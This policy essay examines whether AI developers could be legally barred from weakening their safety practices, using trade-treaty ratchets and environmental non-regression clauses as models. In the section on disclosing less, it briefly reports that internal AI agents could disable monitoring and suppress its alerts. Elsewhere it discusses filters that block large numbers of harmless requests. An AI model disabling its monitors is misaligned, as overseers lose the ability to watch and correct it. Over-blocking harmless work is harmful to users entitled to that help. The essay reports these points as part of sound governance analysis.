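Other proposals would raise every developer to a common standard. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) recommends that regulators use the best commitments made by any company, together with other evidence, to set standards for all of them. Similarly, the EU's code of practice already requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which METR (2025) takes to mean meeting and exceeding best practice. If one developer gave outside testers four weeks, a ratchet would bind only that developer to keep doing so, while a common standard might eventually require its competitors to do the same.

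The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says developers have backslid on their safety commitments, and it wants mandatory standards that developers do not set alone. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* argues that nothing compels developers to follow their own frameworks, a problem that SB 53 now partly addresses. But even if a framework were fully enforceable, a developer could still drop any safeguard that the framework doesn't mention.

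*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. In the eight revisions that developers explained publicly, the explanations omitted 30% of material changes and described another 34% only vaguely. Language models did much of the coding of these changes and no second person checked it independently, so the exact shares are uncertain. A ratchet would need a list like Zhu's, because enforcing it requires tracing the level of each commitment from one version to the next, but the list alone would not stop a developer from weakening a commitment.

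The closest legal equivalent to a safety ratchet is the non-regression clause, in which a country promises not to weaken its environmental laws. NAFTA's investment chapter contained one alongside its ratchet. More than 150 countries have accepted such a clause in at least one investment agreement, according to *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* (Mitchell and Munro, 2023). Most of these clauses apply only if the country weakened its law to encourage investment. As of 2023, nobody had brought an investment claim directly under one, so they offer more experience of drafting than of enforcement.

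### A draft clause

A clause modelled on Article 9.12(1)(c) of the CPTPP might read:

Under a ratchet, a developer could change a listed safety practice only to the extent that the change does not reduce the protection the practice gives against the listed risk, compared with the practice immediately before the change. Any lasting difference in what the developer does would count as a change, whether or not it amends a document. The developer would have to notify an independent reviewer before making a change and show that it meets this requirement. The reviewer could allow a reduction in protection if the developer shows that it has considered the alternatives and that new evidence, a mistaken assumption or an emergency justifies the reduction.

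Under the CPTPP, a government that tightens a listed restriction loses its exemption from the general duty of national treatment. Outside the EU, AI developers have no comparable general duty. The draft therefore directly bans developers from weakening their safety measures, as RCEP bans governments from tightening listed restrictions.

A government wants to list its restrictions in Annex I because it may have to abolish any that it leaves out, whereas a developer would want to list as little as possible, because listing a practice restricts its freedom. A regulator could solve this problem by requiring at least one entry in each important area. Zhu's categories offer a starting point. They cover which risks the developer tests for, what triggers a test, what method it uses, which outsiders take part, what it publishes and what it must do after a bad result, as well as security, other safeguards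 and internal governance.

Each entry would also have to name the risk that the practice addresses, because "outside testing" is too vague to compare from one year to the next. A reviewer could measure an entry such as "weeks of access per model for outside testers checking whether it helps with biological weapons".

The words "immediately before the change" make the clause a ratchet, but they also carry over a loophole from the trade version. If a developer quietly cuts testers' access from four weeks to three, and a year later to two, an auditor who knows only the current practice would compare two weeks with three rather than four. Zhu warns that auditors who work from the current text accept every unannounced change as the new baseline. The port country could have done the same by cutting its ownership cap unlawfully and then amending it again. The clause should therefore state that a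 decrease that breached it does not lower the baseline.

Deciding whether a change has weakened a written commitment is easier than it sounds. Zhu looks for changes in the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up research using a rate such as twice that of 2020 to 2024. The next version referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind could still apply the same standard, but outsiders can no longer check that it does.

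Changes that strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another are harder to judge. Zhu's data included 54 of these among 306 changes, and Zhu counted them as weakened. Suppose a developer gives three testing firms four weeks each and wants to give two firms six weeks each instead. The total is 12 weeks either way. If the reviewer judged each part separately, the developer could extend the time to six weeks but would have to keep all three firms, which brings the total to 18. Most developers would then leave the arrangement alone, even if two longer tests would find more problems. The draft avoids this by having the reviewer compare how well each arrangement protects against the listed risk overall, though that is a harder question to answer.

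### Which level would the ratchet lock?

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for dangerous capabilities every six months. It tests every three months for two years, then switches to every six. Whether it has breached the ratchet depends on whether the reviewer compares the new schedule with the framework or with the developer's earlier practice.

If the baseline is the framework's text, the developer has done nothing wrong, because it promised to test every six months and still does. A ratchet on the text would matter only if the developer wrote the three-month interval into its framework and later removed it. Such a ratchet would have covered Anthropic's 2024 change from three months to six, but it would not cover practice that exceeds what the framework promises.

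Another possible baseline is the practice a developer discloses in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. If those reports showed a test every three months for two years, returning to a test every six months would be a breach. But a system card describes one model at one time, so a reader may learn that a test took place in March but not whether the developer has a policy of testing every three months. The clause would have to specify how much evidence establishes a practice, for instance four tests in a row at the shorter interval.

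The widest baseline is everything the developer does, whether or not it tells anyone. Returning to six months would then be a breach even if the developer had never disclosed the extra tests. This raises the difficulty Viet Nam warned about with licences, but on a larger scale, because a single research team could set a company-wide minimum without knowing it. The reviewer would also need access to internal records, since outsiders could not tell that the extra tests had stopped.

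| What the developer does | Baseline: framework text | Baseline: disclosed practice | Baseline: all practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports tests every three months for two years, then returns to six | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Does the same, but never reports the extra tests | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Runs and reports one extra test before a risky launch | No breach | No breach, if a practice needs repetition | No breach, if a practice needs repetition |
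| Rewrites the framework to promise a test every twelve months, but still tests every three | Breach | No breach | No breach |

The last row shows that a lock on practice would need a lock on the text too. Otherwise a developer could halve its promise without a breach, as long as its behaviour stayed the same for now. Anthropic did something similar when it dropped its pledge to pause, which it had never needed to act on.

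Disclosed practice is probably the most workable addition to the text. The reviewer can establish it from published documents, and the developer knows what it has published. Its weakness, as with *Mobil*, is that a developer can avoid the lock by disclosing less. The law would therefore have to require disclosure of the main practices in each listed area.

### Safeguards have no single scale

Under a treaty ratchet, a reviewer judges each change against a fixed duty. Even when a licence test replaces a percentage cap, the reviewer still asks how foreigners fare compared with nationals. "Safety" is not as clear a standard.

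Suppose a developer replaces a filter that covers most of chemistry and biology with one that covers fewer topics. The old filter stops 900 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, but it also blocks 20,000 of every million harmless ones. The new filter stops 940 of the dangerous requests and blocks only 2,000 of the harmless ones. A reviewer who looked at scope would conclude that the developer had weakened its safeguard, while one who looked at how many dangerous requests get through would conclude that the developer had improved it. A ratchet that locked in the scope would force the developer to keep the worse filter.

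The natural reply is an equivalence test, which would let the developer replace a safeguard if it shows that the new one protects at least as well against the same risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) already takes this approach to its protections against chemical and biological weapons, letting the specifics change as long as the protection does not get weaker. But it gives no outsider the power to decide whether the protection has become weaker.

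Equivalence tests also have limits. Suppose the old and new filters each face a separate set of 1,000 dangerous requests and stop about 90% of them. The margin of error on the difference between them is about 2.6 percentage points, so a reviewer who tolerates no apparent decline will block many harmless replacements. But if the reviewer compares each filter only with the one before it, ten replacements that each lose two points would take the success rate from 90% to 70% without any of them breaching the rule. The reviewer should therefore also compare each new filter with the best earlier one. A new filter might also stop more requests overall but miss the few that would help someone start an epidemic, so the test should give those more weight.

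Retiring a test raises a similar problem. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test of biological knowledge, the test no longer helps a developer tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A strict ratchet would make the developer run it forever. It makes more sense to lock in the question the test was meant to answer, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. The developer could then retire the test once it had a better way of answering that question. If it had none, it could still retire the test, but it should have to admit publicly that it no longer has a good measure of that risk.

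Environmental law shows that even a simple numerical target can be ambiguous. Mitchell and Munro describe an Australian target for 2020 that the government expressed both as 20% of electricity from renewable sources and as 41,000 gigawatt-hours. Officials had overestimated demand, so parliament later cut the second figure to 33,000 and kept the 20%, which weakened the target on only one of the two measures. The same ambiguity arises if a developer tests every three months but starts releasing models twice as often, because it still runs four tests a year but half as many per model.

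Forecasts can also be badly wrong. In 2005, the Czech Republic designed its solar subsidies assuming that solar plants would produce 15 gigawatt-hours in 2010. They produced 616 that year and 2,182 the next, so electricity bills rose sharply and the government cut the subsidies. Mitchell and Munro point out that existing non-regression clauses make no allowance for such mistakes. A developer could easily make a similar one by promising that a person will review every conversation its filter flags, expecting a few hundred a week and getting a million. The draft clause would let the reviewer approve a cheaper method, but the developer should have to record its original assumption when it lists the practice. Otherwise it could later claim that any expensive safeguard had rested on a mistake.

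### A restraint on oneself

A trade ratchet limits a government's power to restrict other people, while a safety ratchet would limit a company's power to relax restraints on itself. Some would say this makes the analogy useless, because a safety ratchet would take freedom away rather than protect it as a trade ratchet does.

The direction alone does not seem decisive, since many countries have accepted non-regression clauses. But it matters in practice, because a trade ratchet has nothing left to lock once a government has removed every restriction on foreign ownership, while a developer can always add safeguards. It could add another test, reviewer or week of delay every year, and each would become permanent. After ten years, it might be spending much of its safety budget on measures that made sense for models it no longer sells.

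A government can also regulate all port owners strictly, but a developer bound to a particular safeguard can't get the same relief by applying a rule to everyone.

One reply is to cap the ratchet by having a regulator define an adequate level of protection, above which the ratchet would not apply. This would also supply the fixed duty that the trade clause has and the draft lacks. The EU's requirement to keep systemic risk acceptable could serve as the cap. But a regulator that could define an adequate level precisely might do better to require it of every developer and leave out the ratchet. The cap therefore helps most when a regulator can tell that a safeguard is clearly more than enough but cannot yet say what the minimum should be.

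### Who judges, and who can complain?

A ratchet adds little if the developer decides for itself whether it has weakened a safeguard. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because the consequences would be so expensive. A developer under a ratchet would have the same incentive not to admit that it had weakened a safeguard.

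The two companies have also disagreed about how much power an outsider should have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block a model's release, while Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse releases that fail its tests. The draft clause falls between these positions, because a developer has to give notice of any change but needs permission only for a decrease. Requiring permission for every change would delay a developer that has to replace a filter the same afternoon because attackers have found a way past it.

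Some evidence suggests that reviewers could apply the textual part of the rule consistently. When Zhu had a language model code the same commitments three times, the runs agreed closely on whether each commitment had changed and in which direction. But all three runs used the same model and instructions, and they show only that the model can recognise weaker wording, which is much easier than recognising weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless developers log and justify their changes. For disputes about protection, the reviewer would need technical staff, test results and access to the models.

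A ratchet also needs someone to bring complaints. Under the CPTPP, the investors who have a financial reason to look for breaches also have the right to sue. By default, the public has neither when an AI developer weakens its safety practice. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, people affected by frontier AI have no means of contesting a laboratory's decision to release a model. Most of them could not show a loss either. If a developer halves its testing and no disaster follows, everyone has faced more risk but nobody has suffered measurable harm.

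The obvious answer is to have a regulator enforce the ratchet, without requiring proof of loss. Employees and outside testers should be able to give it evidence in confidence, since they are the most likely to notice that a practice has stopped. Rival developers have the clearest financial motive to complain, which makes them the nearest equivalent to foreign investors, but they might also use complaints to delay a competitor's launch. The CPTPP's rules on weak cases would help here. They let a tribunal dismiss a claim early if it is manifestly without legal merit, and make whoever brought a frivolous claim pay the other side's costs. A CPTPP tribunal can also accept written submissions from outsiders with a significant interest in the case, which would give civil society groups a voice without a full right to sue.

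The remedy in a safety ratchet would also have to go further than the CPTPP's. Its purpose would be to restore the safeguard, so the reviewer would need the power to order the developer to do so, with fines if the developer refused.

### Ways out

Paragraph 4 of the draft borrows its standard from human rights law. A UN expert on human rights and the environment, whom Mitchell and Munro quote, accepted that governments may sometimes take deliberate steps backwards, but only if they prove that they first considered all the alternatives carefully and that the step is justified. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because the developer holds most of the evidence. Emergency decreases should expire after a fixed time unless the reviewer renews them, or a developer could use a brief emergency to gain a permanent exemption. Pauses in training, which are temporary by design,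 should stay off the list.

The most contested exit concerns competition. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, had suggested in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that voluntary commitments could contain an escape clause. As he recalled in a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the clause might let a developer stop following its commitments if a competitor that did not follow them was close to building more capable models. One critic in that discussion replied that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

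Both have a point. Anthropic's worry about falling behind careless rivals applies to a ratchet too. But developers nearly always have a rival close behind, so a ratchet with a broad exit for competition would rarely constrain them. A narrower exit could require the developer to show that a named safeguard was causing it to fall behind a named competitor, and let it relax only that safeguard until the competitor adopted something similar. Even then, the reviewer would have to check claims about a rival's unreleased models, which neither the developer nor the reviewer may be able to see.

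The developer's right to leave also depends on how the ratchet binds it. If a statute imposes the ratchet, the developer can escape only by moving or by persuading legislators to change the law. If the developer accepts the ratchet by contract, it could have a right to withdraw after giving notice, as CPTPP members do. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives some support for the contractual route. In its mathematical model of an AI race, punishing every company that takes risks can produce bad outcomes for society, while voluntary commitments backed by sanctions produce good ones. But the model does not include a ratchet, and its companies choose what to commit to. A developer under a ratchet would choose only once, when it signed. After that, each safeguard it added in a listed area would bind it automatically.

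## How would developers behave under such a rule?

The draft clause lets a reviewer release a developer from a safeguard that proves unnecessary, but the developer can't be sure in advance that the reviewer will agree. The simplest case to analyze is a strict lock, which allows no release.

### Acting now or waiting for the tests

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's new model needs an extra safeguard. The safeguard costs 2 a month. It averts harm worth 10 a month if the model needs it and achieves nothing otherwise. The model will be in use for 24 months, and after the first three the developer will know from tests whether it needs the safeguard. These numbers are hypothetical.

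A developer that can reverse its decision should adopt the safeguard immediately. If the model needs the safeguard, the net gain is 8 a month for 24 months, or 192. If not, the developer drops it after three months, having spent 6. On average, adopting it immediately is worth 53.4.

Under a strict lock, a developer that adopts an unnecessary safeguard loses 48 instead of 6, so acting now is worth only 24.0. Waiting for the tests is worth 50.4, since the developer loses three months of protection but never adopts a safeguard it doesn't need. A strict lock therefore encourages the developer to wait. Acting early is the better choice if the chance that the model needs the safeguard is at least 20% without a lock, or above 67% with one.

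Even with the release in the draft clause, adopting a safeguard now beats waiting only if the developer is about 90% sure that the reviewer will release the developer as soon as tests show the safeguard is unnecessary.

So far the lock has only done harm, because the developer in the example never drops a safeguard it needs. Suppose instead that it would drop one after month 12 with probability q, perhaps to save money. This would lose 8 a month for a year in the 30% of cases where the model needs the safeguard, or 28.8 on average. Acting now without a lock is then worth 53.4 minus 28.8q, so the strict lock does better once q exceeds about 10%.

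A grace period of three months or more avoids this trade-off, provided that it ends before the temptation arises in month 12. The developer adopts the safeguard now and drops it if the tests show that it is unnecessary. Otherwise, the developer can't drop it once the grace period ends.

| Rule | What the developer does | Value with no backsliding | Value with a 30% chance of backsliding |
|---|---|---|---|
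| No lock | Acts now | 53.4 | 44.8 |
| Strict lock | Waits for the tests | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| Lock after a three-month grace period | Acts now | 53.4 | 53.4 |

### What the example assumes

The example leaves out interest, the cost of switching a safeguard on and off, and any change in the danger over the 24 months. But its biggest assumption is that the developer counts the harm averted as if it were its own loss. Other people would bear most of the harm from a dangerous model. A developer that counts less than two-thirds of that harm waits for the tests even without a lock, because three months of the safeguard cost 6 and avert harm that the developer values at less than 6. The strict lock therefore delays only the more conscientious developers, since the others would wait anyway.

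The example also assumes that the developer adopts a needed safeguard despite the lock. The developer may refuse if the lock continues long after the model is out of use and applies to later models that don't need the safeguard. In that case, the strict lock would have no value.

Test results may take longer than the assumed three months. Anthropic's Karnofsky reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after the company activated its precautionary ASL-3 protections, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. If tests take nine months, acting now is worth 45 without a lock and waiting is worth 36, so the loss from the strict lock is three times as large as before. The strict lock then does better than no lock only if the chance of backsliding is above 31%.

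A three-month grace period would also be too short. The developer would do best to drop the safeguard at month three, while still unsure whether it was needed, and restore it at month nine if the tests showed it was needed, which is worth 39. A grace period should therefore be renewable if the developer shows that the evidence is still unclear. But a developer that can renew indefinitely has less reason to finish its tests, so the number of renewals would need a limit.

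### Delaying precaution

Viet Nam's trade ministry told officials to be careful about granting generous licences because a licence might bind the country. A lawyer at an AI developer could give the same advice about adopting precautionary safeguards.

Anthropic's old policy had a similar effect without any legal lock. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The pressure came from the size of the consequence rather than its permanence, but a ratchet would make every precaution more consequential by making it last.

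Laboratory experiments test permanence more directly. *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas* (Gallier and Sturm, 2021) studied a game in which people contribute to a shared benefit over several periods and may not contribute less than they did in the period before. Participants held back at the start, because a generous contribution would raise their own minimum and expose them to free-riders. Contributions rose later, but not enough to make up for the early losses. The experiment shows that people anticipate a ratchet and adjust before it binds them, which the trade studies could not show. It can't show how large the effect would be among AI developers, because the game leaves out reputation, regulators and employees who care about the result.

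*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, the later paper, suggests an alternative. A regulator could ask developers for new commitments with each major model instead of making the old ones permanent.

### Calling it a pilot

A developer that wants to adopt a safeguard early and stay free to withdraw it can call the safeguard a trial. Trade negotiators do something similar when they exempt trial measures from a standstill.

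Under a ratchet, developers might offer new safety measures as short pilots to avoid being locked in. OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators show what this could look like. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls them a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI has no ratchet to avoid, and a short trial is a sensible way to start something new. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company points out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and says it expects to deepen these relationships.

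Under a ratchet, OpenAI would have to give evaluators at least six weeks in future if Transluce's six weeks counted as an established practice. If they counted as a trial with an end date, OpenAI would have no such obligation and could run one pilot after another for years. To address this, a rule could treat the third similar pilot in a row as an established practice, though some developers would then stop after two pilots.

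The pilots also fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In a Boise State Public Radio report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

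A ratchet would not have made OpenAI give outsiders the access that Altman promised, because OpenAI had never given it and so had no practice to lock in. Enforcing the pledge would require a rule that companies keep their public promises.

### Disclosing less

If a ratchet applies only to the safety practices a developer discloses, the developer can avoid it by leaving extra tests out of its published reports, much as regulators could respond to *Mobil* by recording less.

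California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that disclosure already carries legal risk. According to the Associated Press, the complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports, including one that its internal agents could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The state also argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A company that records a danger and takes a precaution against it also creates evidence that it knew about the danger.

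Saying nothing is also risky, since Bonta complains about OpenAI's lack of transparency too. But a company can limit both risks by publishing what the law requires and little more. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the company was doing less or only reporting less. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve developers against 65 criteria, warns that a developer with fewer public commitments may still have stronger internal processes.

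Confidential reporting could help a reviewer determine what a developer's practice is. As Anthropic explained when it endorsed SB 53, the law requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A similar channel would remove the fear of handing evidence to competitors, but a developer would still have a reason to under-report if the reviewer could turn its answers into obligations.

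### Lowering standards before the rule starts

New Zealand brought its ban on foreign home buyers into force ten weeks before the CPTPP took effect, because a later ban would have had no exemption. An AI developer would have a similar reason to drop extra safeguards before a ratchet started, since the safeguards it had on the first day would become its minimum.

Developers may prefer to revise a demanding commitment before it applies. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before the company first had to meet it. Karnofsky argued against leaving the pause pledge in place until the last possible moment, partly because a late change would look worse than a principled revision. He was defending an open change of policy, not an attempt to evade a rule.

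There is less evidence that developers weaken their actual safeguards. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards when it dropped the pledge. SB 53 also does not appear to have caused a rush to cut safeguards before it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, the first major developer to do so (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). But SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks later, so they had little to gain by cutting safeguards early.

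Legislators could prevent developers from rushing to weaken their safety measures before the rule takes effect by setting the baseline at an earlier date, such as the developer's best practice in the year before the rule was announced. That would be hardest on the developers that had done the most. Every developer would also learn that a future law might lock in whatever it does voluntarily today, so developers might do less even in areas that the ratchet doesn't cover.

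### Promising vaguely

A ratchet locks in little when the promise is vague. The United States got a similar result in several trade agreements with a reservation so broad that the ratchet on market access applied to almost nothing.

AI companies have limited their commitments through narrow scope as well as loose wording. In July 2023 seven of them made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the total later rose to 15. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the first round covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded the models the companies were already selling. The study of twelve developers' frameworks also found revisions that made commitments less specific or weaker, sometimes without explanation.

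Karnofsky's account is close to direct evidence that a ratchet would lead developers to commit to less at the start. He had expected Anthropic to revise its first policy freely. Instead, many people treated any loosening as dishonourable, which worked as an informal ratchet. Had he known this, he writes, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start. He is justifying a change that he led, and hindsight may have strengthened his view. But the response he describes is the same as that of participants in Gallier and Sturm's experiment, who gave less at first because they could not give less later.

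He also argues for flexible wording. When staff think a rigid rule is unreasonable, they may follow its letter and neglect its purpose, while a loosely worded policy can achieve a lot in a company whose employees believe in it. That is a fair point about Anthropic while it has such employees, but flexible wording offers outsiders little protection if they leave or lose influence.

### Choosing what is cheap to keep

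RCEP lets some governments choose which service sectors the ratchet covers, so they can pick sectors they never intended to reform. A developer could similarly list reports and committees, and leave out safeguards that use a lot of computing power or slow its releases.

The earlier example shows how strongly a strict lock could discourage early action. If a safeguard has a 30% chance of averting harm worth 10 a month, adopting it early without a lock is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 3 a month. Under a strict lock, it has to cost less than about 0.5. A developer facing a strict lock would hesitate to adopt a measure like OpenAI's closer monitoring of its training runs, which needs roughly 20% more computing power.

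Anthropic has already moved some way in this direction without a ratchet. Williams and Freund describe the promises it now makes regardless of what its competitors do as relatively modest. The main one is to maintain protections it already had. Anthropic puts more ambitious aims in a separate roadmap, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

Measures that burden developers little can still be good ones. Karnofsky wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain", and a regulator might agree. But a developer under a lock would look for the smallest burden over many years, so it could choose a measure that does little to reduce risk, such as publishing a report that nobody reads.

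### What a developer gains by binding itself

A binding promise could help a developer recruit and keep staff who care about safety. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another says people made career decisions because of the pledge to pause. Karnofsky replies that there is probably some truth in this, but he has seen few specific examples. If the commenters are right, Anthropic benefited from a promise it could revise, and lost some trust when it did. A promise it could not revise would have protected the people who relied on it.

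Customers might not strongly favor a lock. A hospital or bank may pay more for a model if it knows the developer won't quietly weaken the model's security. But Karnofsky also mentions customers who complain when filters block harmless work, and others who ask for exemptions. Those customers would prefer a developer that can loosen a filter once it finds a better way to manage the risk.

A lock could help a company's safety team win arguments about money and time, but a company can get some of this benefit without one. Karnofsky believes Anthropic made its models harder to misuse than it would have without something like its safety policy, because a public goal with leadership support got busy departments to cooperate. Anthropic's published account of its ASL-3 protections had a similar effect, because staff knew they would have to explain any change to a safeguard in the next update. He thinks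 this pressure usually discourages risky changes without ruling out sensible ones.

Protection from competitors is harder to get without a legal rule. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* observes that rivals can undercut a company that spends on safety. When one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's dropped pledge as an excuse. A ratchet on every leading developer would prevent this chain reaction by stopping the first company from weakening its safeguards. It would also give a chief executive an easy answer to investors who asked why the company was still paying for those safeguards.

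By contrast, a ratchet on only one developer keeps that developer's costs up while its competitors cut theirs, which is what participants in Gallier and Sturm's study feared.

### Four gentler versions

A regulator could soften the strict lock in several ways.

With a grace period, every safeguard starts as a trial, so developers have little reason to delay one or give it a special label. They still have reason to hide their practices, draft their entries vaguely and lower their standards before the rule starts, because any safeguard still in place after the grace period will bind them. The rule must also stop them from switching a safeguard off for a day to start a new grace period.

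Under opt-in listing, the developer chooses which safeguards to lock and when. It can test a filter for a year, publish the results and list the filter only if it works. It can disclose a practice without committing to keep it, because only listed practices are binding. The weakness is that the developer may list only safeguards that demand little of it, or none.

An opt-in list could also include promises that start later. Anthropic does something similar: it aims to have outsiders review its Risk Reports regularly now, but guarantees this only for extremely capable models. Karnofsky explains that the later deadline puts pressure on the company to gain experience and gives potential reviewers reason to expect demand for their work.

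A lock that covered only the written framework would not deter developers from taking precautions they left out of it. But it would make them more cautious about what they include, and Karnofsky's remark about a less ambitious first policy suggests this effect could be large.

Developers would also argue over which text the lock covered. A lock on Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 would leave its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy free to change. Locking both would give the company a reason to shorten that policy. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because developers could no longer abandon transparency practices "quietly", but it opposes laws that lock in particular technical methods. A lock on general promises would fit that position better than a lock on the details of a filter.

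The regulator could also give developers credit for a voluntary safeguard instead of locking it in, much as the WTO tried to give governments credit for opening markets voluntarily. It might offer faster reviews, an advantage in public contracts or lower fines after an accident, as long as the developer kept the safeguard. A single regulator couldn't leave giving credit to others, as each trading partner could at the WTO.

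Credit can also persuade some developers that a grace period can't. In the example, a developer that counts only half the harm waits for the tests even if it can reverse its decision, because the first three months of the safeguard cost 6 and it values the harm averted at 4.5. Credit worth a little over 0.5 a month would persuade it to act immediately. The regulator would waste some money on developers that would have acted anyway, and a company could still give up the credit and drop the safeguard when competition intensified.

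| Likely response | Grace period | Opt-in listing | Text-only lock | Credit instead of lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying precaution | Little reason, if the period outlasts the tests | Little reason | Little reason, if the precaution stays out of the text | Developer gains by acting early |
| Calling it a pilot | Little reason | Little reason | Little reason | Depends on whether pilots earn credit |
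| Disclosing less | Still likely | Little reason | Still likely for the framework itself | Developer gains by disclosing |
| Lowering standards before the rule starts | Still likely | Little reason | Likely for written promises | May hold back safeguards until credit begins |
| Promising vaguely | Still likely | Still likely | More likely | Less likely, if credit requires detail |
| Choosing cheap measures | Less likely than under a strict lock | Very likely | Likely in the text | Likely, unless credit reflects the benefit |

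Some of these can work together. For instance, a developer could earn credit for listing a safeguard after a grace period, which would give it a reason to list something more expensive than a report.

### Who would join?

If the rule is voluntary, the developers most likely to weaken their safeguards have the least reason to accept it. In the example, a developer that is certain never to backslide loses 3 by joining a strict lock, because it gives up its early precaution. A developer with a 30% chance of backsliding would do 5.6 better under the lock, but only if its current leaders see backsliding as a mistake they want to prevent, and leaders who expect to want to recover the money spent on safeguards will stay out.

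A grace period makes it easier for a careful developer to join, but it doesn't attract a careless one. The credibility gained by signing might, if customers or recruits started to ask why a company had not signed. The 15 companies that made the White House commitments show that many developers will join a scheme that demands little and has no penalties, but this is weak evidence about how many would join a strict one.

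Careful developers may become less careful if others ignore the rule. Alt, Gallier and colleagues (2022), in *Collective Minimum Contributions to Counteract the Ratchet Effect*, added a common minimum to a ratchet like the one in Gallier and Sturm's game. The minimum made the ratchet work better only when it was binding. When some participants gave less than the minimum, even initially cooperative participants cut their contributions.

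A voluntary scheme would therefore do better with a binding floor for all its members and the ratchet on top. It could also start only once enough developers have joined. The CPTPP took effect only after six governments ratified it, so none of them had to open its markets alone. The founders of an AI scheme could require all the leading developers to sign first, but then any one of them could block the scheme by refusing. If they required only three or four, the scheme could start sooner, but its members would have to keep their safeguards while at least one strong competitor could still drop its own.
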